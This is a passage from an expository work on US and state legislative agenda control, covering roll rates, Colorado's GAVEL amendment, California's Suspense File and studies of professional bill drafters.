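This comparison is harder for a purely preference-based account to explain than a low party roll rate is. But the comparison still relies on knowing where members stand, which researchers mostly estimate from roll-call votes. Napolio and Grose's *Crossing Over* examines the Senate of 1953–1954, in which nine senators died and the party with more seats changed as a result. Most senators served throughout, yet changes in majority control altered both the agenda and how senators voted. This is good evidence that majority status itself matters. It also means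 that a member's voting record partly reflects which party is in charge, so it is an imperfect measure of what the member wants.

Narrow defeats can also indicate whether a party's leaders control which bills reach a vote. In the running example, a bill to move a policy from 54 to 50 would pass narrowly, with most of the majority party on the losing side. Majority leaders who can block such bills prevent these defeats. The minority party cannot block a bill to move a policy from 46 to 50, so it continues to lose close votes.

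Cox and Katz (2003), in *Gerrymandering Roll-Calls*, looked for this pattern with a method from the study of elections. A party that draws district boundaries tries to win many seats narrowly and lose a few heavily. Cox and Katz treated each House vote on which the parties disagreed as if it were a district, and estimated this equation:

s / (1 − s) = e^λ × (v / (1 − v))^ρ

Here, v is the average share of votes that a party's position gets, and s is the share of decisions the party wins. The number ρ measures how strongly wins respond to votes, and λ measures bias. If v is one half and λ is zero, the party wins half the decisions. If v is still one half but λ is 0.5 in the party's favour, it wins about 62 percent.

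Cox and Katz studied recorded votes from 1879 to 2000, excluding those that required a two-thirds majority, and found an overall bias towards the majority party. The bias was strongest in 1889–1910, when Speakers were exceptionally powerful, and in 1961–2000, after the House added liberal members to the Rules Committee. For much of the time between those periods, conservatives from both parties dominated the committee, which gave the minority some ability to block bills too.

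The timing fits the theory, but the bias could have causes other than blocking. Leaders may line up members who are willing to switch their votes if the result is close, and release them if it isn't. Their party would then win many close votes even if it never blocked a bill. Cox and Katz discuss this possibility, and their measure combines its effects with those of blocking. They also control for the possibility that a House moving steadily in one direction would give its majority party a series of easy wins.

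A comparison of the two chambers fits the cartel account less well. Sean Gailmard and Jeffery Jenkins found virtually no difference between the House and Senate majorities' negative agenda power, as Ballard and Curry (2021) note in *Minority Party Capacity in Congress*. The House majority has a Rules Committee that can keep amendments off the floor, while the Senate majority has nothing as strong, and a determined minority there can often hold up a bill by refusing to end debate. If House leaders' procedural powers explained the House majority's low roll rate, we might expect the Senate majority to be rolled much more often.

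Krehbiel would say that similar preferences produce similar roll rates under either chamber's rules. But the Senate's rules may also reduce rolls, because a bill that needs 60 votes to end debate usually needs support from both parties, and bills with broad support seldom roll anyone. The similarity shows that a low roll rate does not require the House's procedures, though those procedures may still have an effect in the House.

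### When the majority wants a bill and loses

Leaders can also fail when they bring up a bill that most of their party wants and it is defeated, as with bill D in the table. Clarke, Monroe and Jenkins (2017), in *From Rolls to Disappointments*, call this a disappointment. It is a failure of positive agenda power, whereas a roll is a failure of negative agenda power. They listed every disappointment the majority party suffered on final passage of House bills from 1877 to 2014.

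Rolls and disappointments have both been rare in the modern House, with disappointments nearly as common as rolls. Disappointments have often involved major subjects, including government spending, the debt limit, foreign aid and energy. Clarke and colleagues point out that party leaders now seldom bring up a bill unless they know they have the votes.

This makes a low roll rate look less distinctive. If leaders count votes in advance and avoid any kind of loss, they will have few rolls and few disappointments. They will hold back some bills that most of their party dislikes and others that it likes but cannot pass. Someone outside the leadership sees only that neither kind came to a vote.

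### Votes inside committees

Studies of final passage leave out most bills because committees have already removed them. Roughly 85 percent of bills do not survive committee, while nearly 90 percent of those that a committee recommends pass a floor vote. Records of committee decisions are much less complete than records of floor votes.

The bills that get through come overwhelmingly from the majority party. Cox and McCubbins recount that in the 2003–2004 Congress, the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee reported 64 bills, 61 of them sponsored by Republicans, who were then in the majority. Two of the three Democratic bills passed the House. Both concerned relations with Burma, and just two members voted against them.

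The same committee also shows how control of the schedule can strengthen control of the text. Its chair, Bill Thomas, changed a contested bill on employer pensions, brought the new version up at a meeting that began at 11 p.m., and insisted that members be ready to vote on it the next morning. The voting record would not show how little time members had to read the new version.

*The U.S. House Committee Votes Dataset*, introduced by Ryan and Bell (2022), lets researchers study committee votes in bulk. It covers the Congresses from January 1995 to January 2025, but the method for updating it changed for Congresses from 2017 onwards, so comparisons across that point need some care. According to Ballard and Curry, earlier work by Josh Ryan found that bills with minority-party support in committee were more likely to succeed later.

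That finding is useful because it comes from a stage when the bill could still change. A committee that wins over minority members may have altered the text to do so, or may have started with an uncontroversial bill. Like floor votes, committee votes cover only the bills that were brought up. The chair decides which bills the committee considers, and if the chair never schedules a markup, there is no vote to study.

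### Bills that divide the majority

Ballard and Curry tested the cartel theory differently. If majority-party leaders keep divisive subjects off the floor, bills on those subjects should come to a vote less often, especially when the minority party is united and could exploit the split. They examined every House bill introduced from 1985 to 2006, except non-substantive ones such as those naming buildings. For each of 20 policy topics, they used roll-call votes to estimate how widely opinions varied within each party.

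A bill had about a 5 percent chance of reaching a final-passage vote when one party was united on the topic and the other was divided, regardless of which party was united. The chance was lower for other combinations. Ballard and Curry take this as evidence that a united minority party can influence the House agenda, although most theories attribute control of the agenda entirely to the majority.

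They also looked at years in which the minority party held the White House. In those years, the pattern appeared on topics that the president had raised in a State of the Union address, but they found no clear effect on other topics. On the president's topics, when the minority party was united, 2 percent of bills became law if the majority was divided, compared with 1 percent if the majority was united.

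Congress has to act on spending bills, debt-limit increases and many renewals of expiring programs even when the majority party is divided. Ballard and Curry cite an estimate that such compulsory business can make up as much as half of the floor agenda. In earlier work, they found that the majority party needed minority votes to pass 46 percent of the bills that cleared the House between 1981 and 2016.

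The results are weaker evidence against the cartel theory than they might seem. Ballard and Curry measured division by topic, and a topic that divides a party can include many bills that unite it. Leaders might bring up those bills and block the rest. The estimates also come only from votes on bills that reached the floor, so a party could have looked united on labour, for example, if its leaders had blocked every divisive labour bill.

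Their case studies give more detail about particular bills. In 1993, Democratic leaders brought up the North American Free Trade Agreement although their party was badly split. It passed with the support of 75 percent of House Republicans, while 156 Democrats, 60 percent of the party, voted against it. This counts as a roll of the majority party, even though its leaders chose to hold the vote. A Democratic president wanted the agreement, but many of the party's House leaders opposed it. Ballard and Curry describe a similar choice in 2013, when Republican leaders, worried about their party's reputation with women, allowed a vote on the Democrats' version of the Violence Against Women Act. It passed, although Republicans voted against it 138 to 87.

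The 2006 renewal of the Voting Rights Act shows the opposite problem. Many members of the Republican majority wanted to loosen federal control over Southern states' election rules or drop the requirement for bilingual ballots. Democrats united behind the existing draft and said they would oppose the bill if it changed. Republican leaders brought the draft to the floor as written and allowed amendments, but a majority of Republicans repeatedly failed to get the changes they wanted. The bill then passed easily. Because most Republicans voted for it, its final passage does not count as a roll, even though the minority party got the text it wanted.

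### Bills that never reached a vote

Andrew Ballard has tried to fill the gap that blocked bills leave in the record by using the text of bills that never reached a final-passage vote to estimate how each member would have voted on them. His method covers the House and the Senate, according to American University's *SPA Professor Examines Agenda Control in House and Senate*. Using a version of the method in his dissertation, *Party Power, Constituency Preferences, and Legislative Decision-Making in Congress*, he found that the majority party exercised negative agenda power and also considerable positive agenda power.

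Predicting votes from bill text addresses Krehbiel's objection more directly than any roll rate can, because it includes the bills that gatekeepers may have stopped. But the connection between text and votes has to be estimated from bills that did get a vote. If leaders block bills because they would divide members in unusual ways, the estimates are least reliable for those bills. Many introduced bills are also unfinished, and a committee might have rewritten them before a floor vote, so members would have voted on a different text.

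Estimating that members would have passed a bill does not show that anyone blocked it. The sponsor may never have pressed for a vote, or the committee may have put the same provision into a larger bill. To distinguish these cases from blocking, a researcher would need evidence from outside the voting record, such as a sponsor's requests for a markup or a chair's reasons for refusing one.

Even a method based on text misses proposals that were never drafted. A member who expects a chair to ignore a proposal may not ask for a draft, and how often this happens cannot be measured from voting records.

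Voting records also cannot show an option that a drafter, human or AI, left out, such as the customers' right to sue in the data-breach example. If that bill passed with broad support from both parties, it would count as neither a roll nor a disappointment.

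## State legislatures with and without gatekeeping

The US states have 99 legislative chambers, two in every state except Nebraska, and their rules differ on who can keep a bill from a vote. In some, a committee chair can ignore a bill, as in Congress. In others, the committee has to vote on it. Colorado switched to requiring a vote in 1989, and California has used both rules at once, for different bills.

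These differences help address Krehbiel's objection that a majority party may lose few votes simply because few bills would divide it. Suppose the majority party in a House is never rolled, and the House then abolishes blocking while its members and existing policies stay the same. Majority rolls should rise if leaders had been blocking bills (to 20 in the earlier example with 100 policies) and stay at zero if there had been nothing to block.

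The minority party's roll rate should fall instead. In the same example, it drops from 62.5 to 50 percent because the minority loses as many votes as before, but 20 more bills that it supports reach the floor.

### Colorado before and after 1989

Until 1989, a committee chair in Colorado could kill a bill by never scheduling it, which insiders called a pocket veto. Wayne Knox, a Democrat who spent most of his 32 years in the state House in the minority, recalled in CPR News' *Want A Congress That Gets It Done?* that a chair could put a bill "in his desk and forget about it." A Rules Committee could also hold back bills that other committees had approved. The majority party's caucus could bind its members to vote together, and in 1987 the Republican caucus used this power to settle a series of budget cuts before any public hearing. An archive description in SNAC, a catalogue of historical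 records, lists that decision and the pocket vetoes as the motives for the change that followed.

Knox first asked the legislature to put a constitutional amendment on the ballot that would guarantee every bill a hearing and a vote. A House committee heard his proposal and voted it down along party lines. A coalition of 23 groups then gathered signatures to put the same idea directly to voters, who approved it in November 1988 by 72 percent to 28. It is called the GAVEL amendment, short for "Give a Vote to Every Legislator".

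*Historical Information on Specific Legislative Rules and Constitutional Provisions* (King, 2026), by the Colorado legislature's research staff, describes the central duty. Leaders must assign every introduced bill to a committee, which must consider it on its merits and vote on it. *There Isn’t an Option to “Pull” a bill in Colorado*, which Colorado Senate Republicans wrote with the help of a former Senate majority leader, explains the other parts to constituents who ask for a bill to be withdrawn. Even the sponsor cannot withdraw a bill after introducing it, because one legislator could then deny the public a hearing.

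| Step | Before GAVEL | Under GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Leaders chose the committee | Leaders still choose it |
| Committee | The chair could leave a bill unscheduled | The committee must hold a hearing and vote |
| Calendar | The Rules Committee could hold a bill back | Bills appear in the order in which committees report them |
| Party caucus | Could bind members to vote together | Cannot commit members to vote a particular way |

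The Colorado General Assembly's *House Rules at a Glance* (2024) lists the Speaker's powers to appoint the majority party's committee members, name the chairs and refer bills. Leaders have used such powers to create what CPR News calls "kill committees", filled with members from safe districts who will reliably vote down the bills leaders send them. Members in competitive districts then don't have to take a position on those bills.

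GAVEL therefore took the gatekeeping right from the chair but still let a committee majority reject a bill. On our 0-to-100 scale, suppose the status quo is 80 and the floor would change it to 50. A chair who wants 70 can no longer prevent a committee vote on the bill, but if most committee members also want 70, they will vote it down and policy will stay at 80. The public at least learns who stopped it. How much policy changes depends on whether leaders can find enough reliable members for the committee, and whether they see the threat in time to send the bill there.

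Mike Coffman, a Republican who served in the Colorado legislature before going to Congress, said that GAVEL "revolutionized the process" and contrasted it with the US House, where he felt like a bystander. That is the view of a moderate who had fought his own leaders over immigration, and moderates should gain most when leaders lose the power to block bills.

Voting records support a more modest version of his claim. Cox, Kousser and McCubbins (2010), in *Party Power or Preferences?*, compared votes in the Colorado House before and after the amendment, with Republicans in the majority both times. Hamm (2019), in *An Assessment of State-Legislative Research*, reports that once Republican leaders lost the power to block bills, their party was rolled more often and the bills that passed tilted further to the left.

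The evidence for a shift in policy is stronger than the evidence for a change in roll rates. Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins*, a set of notes on a 2005 draft, describes rolls as rare with or without agenda control and the difference in roll rates as very weak. It describes the evidence on the direction of policy as more convincing, because the Republican majority let through far more leftward bills after it lost its blocking powers. A bill can move policy to the left without rolling a Republican majority if just over half the party supports it, so a count of rolls misses some of the change.

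Mike Binder and Vladimir Kogan, who wrote a chapter on GAVEL with Thad Kousser in *State of change*, reached a similar conclusion. Binder told CPR News that the Speaker, the governor and the vast majority of legislators stayed the same, which makes the comparison useful. He and Kogan also suggested that the additional votes exposed a split between rural and suburban Republicans, which may have helped Democrats win the legislature in the 2000s. That effect is hard to test because so much else changed in Colorado politics over those years. Kousser worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

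Voters approved GAVEL and a 120-day limit on legislative sessions on the same day in 1988, and King's history gives January 3, 1989, as the effective date for both. A shorter session alone seems unlikely to make the majority lose more votes, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule it out. Comparisons with later years are even harder because voters adopted term limits in 1990 and a new limit on bills took effect in 1991.

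### California's Suspense File

California allows a comparison of bills with and without gatekeeping in a single session, with the same members voting on both. Kousser (2010) explains in *What Democrats Must Give Up to Restore True Majority Rule* that the rules of both chambers guaranteed each bill a hearing and a recorded vote in a policy committee, and a floor vote if it reached the floor. The Appropriations Committee stood between those two steps. If its staff estimated that a bill would cost the state $150,000 a year or more, the bill went onto the Suspense File, a list that the committee held until shortly before the deadline for reaching the floor.

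The committee then took up a hundred or more of these bills at one hearing. The day before, party leaders met with the committee's chair and staff to decide which bills would get a vote. The other bills died without a vote. Leaders also rewrote some of the bills they let through and presented the new text to the committee as settled. Members who resisted could lose their seats on the committee, as two senators did in 2005 and two more in 2007. A former chair of the Senate committee wrote that the process served partly "to reward or punish members without a public vote."

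The fiscal argument for the file is that the committee can compare the expensive bills with one another and with the money available if it waits until it has seen them all. Kousser accepts this as a reason to hold the bills for a joint hearing, but not as a reason to let leaders deny some of them a vote.

Cheaper bills bypassed the file, so leaders could not use it to stop them. Cox and colleagues compared the two groups using votes on the Assembly floor in 1993–1994, when Democrats held the majority. They classified a bill as rightward if legislators on the right were more likely to vote for it than those on the left.

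| Bills that passed the Assembly floor | Number rightward | Share rightward |
|---|---|---|
| Came off the Suspense File | 8 | 8% |
| Bypassed the Suspense File | 84 | 14% |

These percentages imply about 100 Suspense bills and 600 others. If the Suspense bills had been rightward at the same rate as the others, there would have been 14 rightward Suspense bills, which differs from the actual count by about six. If the two groups had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The California result on policy direction is therefore suggestive, but it would be fairly weak evidence on its own.

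The roll rates support the same conclusion. Hamm reports that Republicans, then the minority, were rolled significantly more often on Suspense bills than on the others, which matches the pattern in our example. Colorado's majority was Republican and California's was Democratic, and in each state bills the minority party tended to like became scarcer under agenda control. A general policy shift to the left or right could not easily explain both results.

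Expensive bills might divide members differently from cheap ones under any procedure. But Suspense bills were only slightly more contested than the others, passing by an average of 60 votes to 13 compared with 61 to 10. Cox and colleagues also got similar results when they matched Suspense bills with others that had gone through the same committee and had the same fiscal labels.

The same votes show how blocking distorts estimates of what legislators want. Cox and colleagues found few members in the middle when they placed them on a left-right scale using only Suspense bills, but the same members looked more moderate, and the parties closer together, when they used the other bills. Moderate Democrats had fewer chances to vote with Republicans on Suspense bills because leaders had removed many of the bills that would have led them to do so. Researchers who estimate preferences from votes in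 Congress face the same distortion but have no second set of bills to compare.

California's threshold also gave a bill's drafter some influence. By delaying a program or narrowing eligibility, the drafter might bring the estimated cost below $150,000 and keep the bill out of the leaders' control. Drafting has a similar effect in the US House, where a bill's provisions determine which committees receive it.

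### Comparing all the chambers

Colorado and California may both be unusual. Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman's *Legislative Organization and the Second Face of Power* (2013), which began as a 2011 draft by Anzia and Cohn, covers all 99 state legislative chambers. Its title refers to Bachrach and Baratz's idea that some power consists of keeping questions from coming up.

Anzia and Jackman coded whether a committee could refuse to hear a bill, whether it could refuse to report one to the floor, and whether the majority party's leaders set the floor calendar. Their data came from the National Conference of State Legislatures' surveys and their own survey of legislative clerks. They used regressions to test whether these rights predicted how often the majority party was rolled in the 1999–2000 session.

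Majority roll rates were significantly lower where the majority could block bills in committee and where it could block them between committee and the floor. In *Comparing Leviathans*, Shor and Kistner (2023) summarize the result as showing that committee rights had this effect where the majority party also chose the committee's members. This fits what happened in Colorado, where leaders who had lost the pocket veto turned to their power over committee membership.

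Jackman later found that the majority's gatekeeping was weaker in chambers where members vote on committee appointments on the floor, or where they can force a particular bill out of committee. This fits Crombez and colleagues' finding that absolute gatekeeping rights are rare.

Comparing chambers at one time makes it hard to isolate the effect of their rules, because the chambers differ in many other ways. Jackman's dissertation, *The institutional foundations of majority party power*, which includes the study with Anzia, controls for other possible causes of majority power, but it can only control for those that have been measured. A united party might also be more willing to give its leaders blocking rights, and it would have a low roll rate with or without them.

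Nebraska is unusual because its legislators run without party labels and do not organize the chamber by party. The 2011 draft compared Nebraska's majority roll rate, 20.5 percent, with those of matched chambers. Cartel theory predicts a high rate in a chamber with no cartel. But nonpartisan elections may also attract members who care less about voting with their party, which could produce a high rate even if somebody were blocking bills. Nebraska is therefore consistent with the regressions but adds little to them.

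A low roll rate matters more if blocking also changes state policy. *Stalemate in the States* examined policy change across many state legislatures from 1995 to 2014 and found less change where the rules gave more negative agenda control, as we should expect from the block-out zone. It interprets the majority party in those chambers as an additional veto player, an actor whose agreement a new law needs.

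### The same rules under different majorities

Shor and Kistner show that a chamber's roll rate can change a lot even when its rules stay the same, so rules alone do not determine it. They collected 687,415 floor votes on bills in all 50 states from 2011 to 2023, including votes on amendments, procedure, and final passage. The majority roll rate averaged 1.2 percent overall, 1.6 percent under Republican majorities, and 0.4 percent under Democratic ones.

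In most states where both parties held a majority during the period, Republican majorities were rolled more often than Democratic ones, so the gap does not arise only because Republicans tend to govern in states with weaker blocking rules. The New Hampshire House had a roll rate of 4.5 percent under Republicans, 0.9 percent after Democrats took over for 2013–2014, and 20 percent when Republicans returned. In Colorado, Republican majorities were rolled more than ten times as often as Democratic ones, although GAVEL applied to both parties throughout.

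Democratic majorities in Colorado were seldom rolled even though they had no pocket veto, so a mandatory vote may not be enough to open up the agenda. The majorities may have agreed among themselves on most bills, used their control of committee seats well, or persuaded doubtful members before the vote. Roll rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Shor and Kistner find several signs that divisions within the majority party affect how often it is rolled. Republican majorities with a wider range of views were rolled more often, and the relationship was about twice as strong in committee as on final passage. Within the same chamber, Republican majorities were also rolled more often as the two parties' median members moved apart. This is surprising because, according to one well-known theory, a party gives its leaders more power when it is further from its opponents. Shor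 and Kistner suggest that most of the party may have moved away from the center while a moderate wing stayed behind. Neither relationship appeared under Democratic majorities.

The leaders' own views may matter as well. In separate work, Shor found that Republican majorities were rolled substantially more often when their leaders were more moderate than the caucus. A moderate leader may be less inclined to block a moderate bill. Kinnard and Patty model this problem, in which a party gives its powers to someone whose goals differ from its own.

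Wikisum's notes on the published article by Cox and colleagues include a broader objection. The minority did badly and the majority did well whether or not leaders could block bills, so Wikisum concludes that persuasion and party unity must matter even more than formal agenda powers.

The objection is right about the size of the effect, but the large remaining gap does not show that leaders persuaded anyone. Members' own preferences can produce lopsided results, as the example without gatekeepers showed.

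Better evidence of party pressure comes from members who no longer need the party's help. Hamm describes Clark's study of five legislatures, which compared returning members, members forced out by term limits who wanted another office, and members leaving with no such plans. The last group was less disciplined than returning members on procedural votes. This suggests that leaders influence how members vote, at least on procedure, and that some of this influence depends on members' careers.

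Formal powers, shared preferences and persuasion also work together. A leader who has already blocked the most divisive bills needs to win fewer votes by persuasion. The number of bills a rule affects can understate its importance. The California comparison depended on about six bills, but only expensive bills went onto the Suspense File.

### The time it takes to hear every bill

Colorado's legislature must hear and vote on every bill, and it makes time for this partly by limiting the number of bills. Each of its 100 legislators may introduce five bills in a regular session. This limit allows at most 500 bills, and fewer if members share them, because a bill with two main sponsors counts toward both members' limits. Spending bills and bills from certain committees are exempt, and members can ask a special committee for permission to exceed the limit.

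The limit predates GAVEL, so Colorado's legislature already had a way to control its workload when voters required a hearing for every bill. According to King, legislators could introduce six bills per session from 1977, then six in odd-numbered years and four in even-numbered years from 1984. The present limit of five a year allows the same two-year total as the 1984 limit.

The US House has no such limit. Its members introduced 3,265 bills in the first eight months of 2026. Under Colorado's limit, its 435 members could introduce 2,175 a year, plus any exempt bills. Giving each of the 3,265 bills an hour in committee would take 3,265 hours, not counting second hearings or debate on amendments. Committees could technically meet the duty to hear every bill by giving hopeless ones five minutes each, but members and the public would learn very little from such short hearings.

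A limit on how many bills each member may introduce is also a form of gatekeeping, though it does not depend on what a bill would do. Under a five-bill limit, a member with six ideas must drop one or find a colleague to introduce it. The limit would keep the number of hearings manageable even if AI systems made bills much easier to write, but bills could still get longer. Colorado's constitution also confines each bill to a single subject, which makes it harder to get around the limit by combining unrelated proposals.

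When a legislature has no duty to hear every bill, someone has to choose which ones get time. In Arizona, committee chairs choose, and some favor their own bills. Arizona Agenda's *The Gatekeepers* reports that more than 40 percent of the bills one Senate finance committee voted on were its chair's own, while very few Democratic bills got a hearing. A chair there told the outlet that he kills five of his own bills to make room for better policy.

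Colorado's guarantee moves some of the competition for time to the floor. Because the session has a fixed closing date, opponents who cannot win a vote can try to delay a bill until the session ends, for example by asking for a long bill to be read aloud in full. In January 2024 the Democratic majority in the House placed strict requirements on such requests, according to the Denver Gazette's *Colorado General Assembly implements rule changes for final days of 2024 session* (2024). Leaders who can no longer hold back a bill therefore have a reason to restrict the minority's ability to delay bills.

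CPR News reported that five other states required committees to hear and vote on every bill as of 2019, but only Colorado had put the duty in its constitution, which legislators cannot change by themselves. The duty protects introduced bills. It can help with an option missing from a bill's text only if someone notices the omission. Colorado's hearings include public testimony, which gives outsiders a chance to notice it. In the data-breach example, a customer could ask the committee why the bill does not let people sue, but a member would still have to offer the amendment and win the vote.

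## Studies of drafting staff and outside bill writers

Sponsors usually don't write the bills that committees hear. In *The Politics of Legislative Drafting*, Nourse and Schacter (2002) studied how the US Senate Judiciary Committee drafts legislation and concluded that staffers, lobbyists and professional drafters write the laws, rather than elected members. Their sample was small and came almost entirely from one committee, so the study doesn't establish how typical that committee was.

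Three later studies had a broader scope. Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, asked congressional drafters how they work and whether they know the rules that courts use to interpret statutes. Shobe (2014), in *Intertemporal Statutory Interpretation and the Evolution of Legislative Drafting*, traced the growth of professional drafting since the 1970s. Cross and Gluck (2020), in *The Congressional Bureaucracy*, interviewed staff in nine nonpartisan offices that serve Congress, including the House and Senate legislative counsel.

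| Study | People interviewed | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Nourse and Schacter | 18 counsels, of whom 16 worked for the Judiciary Committee and 2 for the Senate drafting office | Open-ended questions, starting with the person's most recent bill |
| Gluck and Bressman | 137 congressional staff in 2011–2012, including 28 from the two drafting offices | 171 standard questions, with room for comments |
| Shobe | 7 people in 2011: three committee staff, two House drafters and two lawyers from Congress's research service | Open-ended questions, supplemented by his own time as an intern in the House drafting office |
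| Cross and Gluck | More than 20 nonpartisan and 20 partisan staff in 2017–2019 | Confidential interviews |

### How much the professionals write

One person in Gluck and Bressman's survey said that legislative counsel draft 99 percent of statutory text. House drafters told Shobe that "essentially all" legislation passes through their office, although the office's website at the time said "most". Judiciary Committee staff, however, told Nourse and Schacter that they used the Senate's drafters mainly for formatting and cross-references.

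None of these figures comes from a count of bills. They also measure different things, because a bill can pass through the office without counsel writing most of it, as when counsel tidies up a lobbyist's finished draft. The Judiciary Committee is unusual because nearly all its staff are lawyers, who consider themselves able to draft their own text. The Senate office was also smaller then than it later became. Counsel probably handle most bills and write much of the text, but the interviews do not support a precise share.

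Gluck and Bressman's survey is the best evidence on how drafters work. It covered about a fifth of the roughly 650 counsels in Congress, split almost equally between Republicans and Democrats. But the participants were volunteers. Compared with a sample of other counsels, they were older and had attended higher-ranked law schools, so the survey may overstate how much the typical drafter knows about the courts.

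Even this group often ignored the courts' rules. Judges tend to assume that Congress avoids redundant words, for example, but drafters said they sometimes add them to satisfy a political supporter. They also said they do not consult dictionaries, which judges often use to work out what Congress meant. Nourse and Schacter had similarly found that courts value clear text, whereas people in Congress care more about getting something done and reaching agreement, sometimes by writing text on the Senate floor at the last minute.

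The drafters insisted that members remain in charge. More than 100 of the 137 said a bill's explanatory record was equally reliable whether a member or a staffer had written it. "Everything staff does members approve, and everything members say is written by staff," one explained. Others pointed out that staff who disagree with their members lose their jobs.

That gives staff a good reason to avoid open disagreement, but members still may not notice every choice. Staff also have an interest in describing themselves as faithful to their employers. In the second article from the same survey, Bressman and Gluck (2014) found that one group works out a bill's policy with members, while nonpartisan professionals often write the text. These professionals are not directly accountable to members and may not have been present when members struck the deal.

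Congress now relies much more on professional drafters. According to Shobe, the House drafting office grew from 14 lawyers to 47 between 1975 and 2011, and the Senate office grew from 11 to 35. The House office had 78 lawyers in 2025, but their average experience had fallen by 22 percent since the 2019–2020 Congress, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

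Shobe searched the text of new public laws and found 285 defined terms in 1973 and 1,435 in 2009. Some of the increase reflects longer laws, but the number per hundred pages still rose from about 26 to 41. Sections setting out exceptions rose from fewer than one per hundred pages to nearly four. Shobe thinks the drafting offices are largely responsible, because their lawyers encourage members to define terms and spell out exceptions. Courts that read statutes more literally could also have pushed Congress in this direction, and his counts do not show how much each contributed.

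### How a definition can reverse a bill

A definition can change a policy more than the number legislators argue about. Suppose current law fines a company $30 for each customer it fails to tell about a data breach, and defines "customer" as anyone with an account. A company that loses the records of 10 million account holders and tells none of them owes $300 million, even though only 2 million of them pay for its service.

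A new bill raises the fine from $30 to $60 per customer, and its definitions section defines "customer" as a person who has paid for a service in the past year. The company would then owe $60 for each of 2 million people, or $120 million, down from $300 million. A summary could accurately say that the bill doubles the fine per customer, even though the company would pay 60 percent less.

The new fine averages $12 across all 10 million account holders. A floor median who wants $60 for every account holder should therefore vote against this bill, because $12 is further from her goal than the current $30. She may vote for it because the debate is about $30 and $60, and the definition looks like a minor technical detail.

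Once someone does the multiplication, a short amendment can fix the definition, if the rules for debate allow amendments. A single verb can matter as much as the definition. If the old law said the agency "shall" impose the fine and the new one says it "may", the agency can choose to collect nothing.

Drafters also make a choice when they leave a word undefined. Counsel gave Shobe the example of a Nebraska law that allowed parents to leave a "child" at a hospital without fear of prosecution. The law was meant to protect newborns, but it did not define "child", and parents from around the country left children of all ages, including teenagers, at Nebraska hospitals.

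Legislation can be vague for reasons other than poor drafting. Among Gluck and Bressman's respondents, 99 percent cited the need for consensus as a cause of ambiguity in legislation, and 93 percent cited the complexity of the subject. Members who cannot agree on who counts as a customer may prefer to leave the question to an agency or a court. A drafter who filled that gap would be settling a dispute the members had deliberately left open.

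### Why counsel can advise but rarely refuse

Legislative counsel are well placed to notice such problems. Before drafting, they usually meet the member's staff and ask whom the policy applies to, who will enforce it, what happens if someone breaks it and how it fits with existing law. Many staff do not know the existing law well. When they answer these questions, they may make policy decisions they had not realized the bill required.

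Drafters sometimes think of a case that nobody else has considered. Shobe reports that when members wanted to penalize imports of dog and cat fur, the drafters asked what would happen to an owner whose pet died abroad. The law now exempts owners who bring home a dead pet, including one preserved by taxidermy. This hardly controversial policy decision began with the drafters' question.

Legislative counsel's neutrality makes their advice easier to accept, because members are less likely to suspect a trick than if the same change came from the other party. A committee staffer told Shobe that both parties took counsel's suggestions "nine times out of ten", even after negotiators considered the text closed. Counsel also tend to stay for decades. The lawyer who led the House drafting of President Obama's health care law had worked on President Clinton's failed bill almost twenty years earlier.

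The Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel says it "refrains from formulating policy". According to Cross and Gluck, counsel will not judge a bill's merits but will recommend wording and suggest provisions to add. That distinction is clear enough for a cross-reference but harder to maintain for a definition or an exemption, where better wording often requires deciding who benefits.

Counsel generally cannot stop a member from introducing a bill. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, members wanted to ban gifts from energy companies to employees of the agency that regulated offshore drilling. Counsel told them that existing law already banned such gifts. Members introduced the bill anyway to show that they were acting.

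A refusal by counsel to draft a bill would achieve little, because members don't have to use the drafting offices and can introduce text from elsewhere. Counsel therefore have drafting power, perhaps a good deal of it, but no gatekeeping right. Their influence depends on members continuing to trust them and find them useful.

Drafting counsel do have some control over timing. The Senate office puts bills in conference first, then amendments for the floor, then amendments for committees, and new bills last. Shobe notes that such priorities slightly favor the majority party, which controls the committees. A member with a new idea may have to wait, but the order depends on the stage a bill has reached, so counsel cannot use it to hold back policies they dislike.

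Another nonpartisan office, the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, edits laws after members have voted and arranges them into the US Code, the official collection of federal law by subject. Cross and Gluck describe how its staff reorder sections, tidy language and move some enacted text into notes. A reader who consults only the main text can miss provisions that Congress passed, although the office had no say in whether they passed.

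### Where one office drafts every bill

Some state legislatures require bills to go through a drafting office. Wisconsin's Legislative Reference Bureau, which dates from 1901, drafts the bills that members introduce. In Minnesota, the Revisor of Statutes must approve a bill's form before a member can introduce it.

In principle, this makes the drafting office a gatekeeper, because a member whose draft it refused or never finished would have no other way to introduce the bill. Legislatures limit this risk by confining the office to questions of form and legal effect and requiring it to serve every member. The office can return a bill that amends a section that no longer exists, but it can't return one because it disagrees with the policy.

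Delay is harder to rule out. If 100 members each ask for five bills in the month before a filing deadline, the office needs to finish about 25 drafts every working day. A member whose request arrives late, or whose instructions are vague, may miss the deadline even if no one refuses the request. The order in which the office takes requests has some of the same effects as a committee chair's schedule.

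Requiring all members to use one drafting office can also make them more equal. The Parliamentary Counsel's Office in New South Wales, Australia, drafts every bill for the state's parliament, and LSJ's *Keepers of the book* describes a separate program within it for non-government bills. An opposition member therefore gets drafting help from the same office as a minister. Where the service is optional, a member with good committee staff or well-funded allies has more alternatives than one without them.

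A drafting office's staffing matters more when legislators have to use that office. Around 1970, a former California state senator then serving in the US House recalled that California's legislative counsel had employed 46 lawyers, while the House drafting office had about 14. A legislature that made its drafting office compulsory without enough lawyers would create a bottleneck before bills reached committee.

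In Britain, ministers' departments decide the policy of government bills, and specialist lawyers called parliamentary counsel write them. *Their word is law* (Page 2009) describes these lawyers' work in its title as "creative policy analysis". The head of their office told the journalist Suzannah Brecknell that when something is very difficult to draft, "it means the policy doesn't make sense". A department that hears this from counsel may have to rethink the policy before ministers can introduce a bill.

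*Our forgotten constitutional guardians* draws on interviews with parliamentary counsel and senior House of Commons clerks. It describes both groups as an early check on whether a bill is constitutional, and in some cases possibly the last one. This role goes beyond drafting, but the evidence for it comes partly from the people who perform it.

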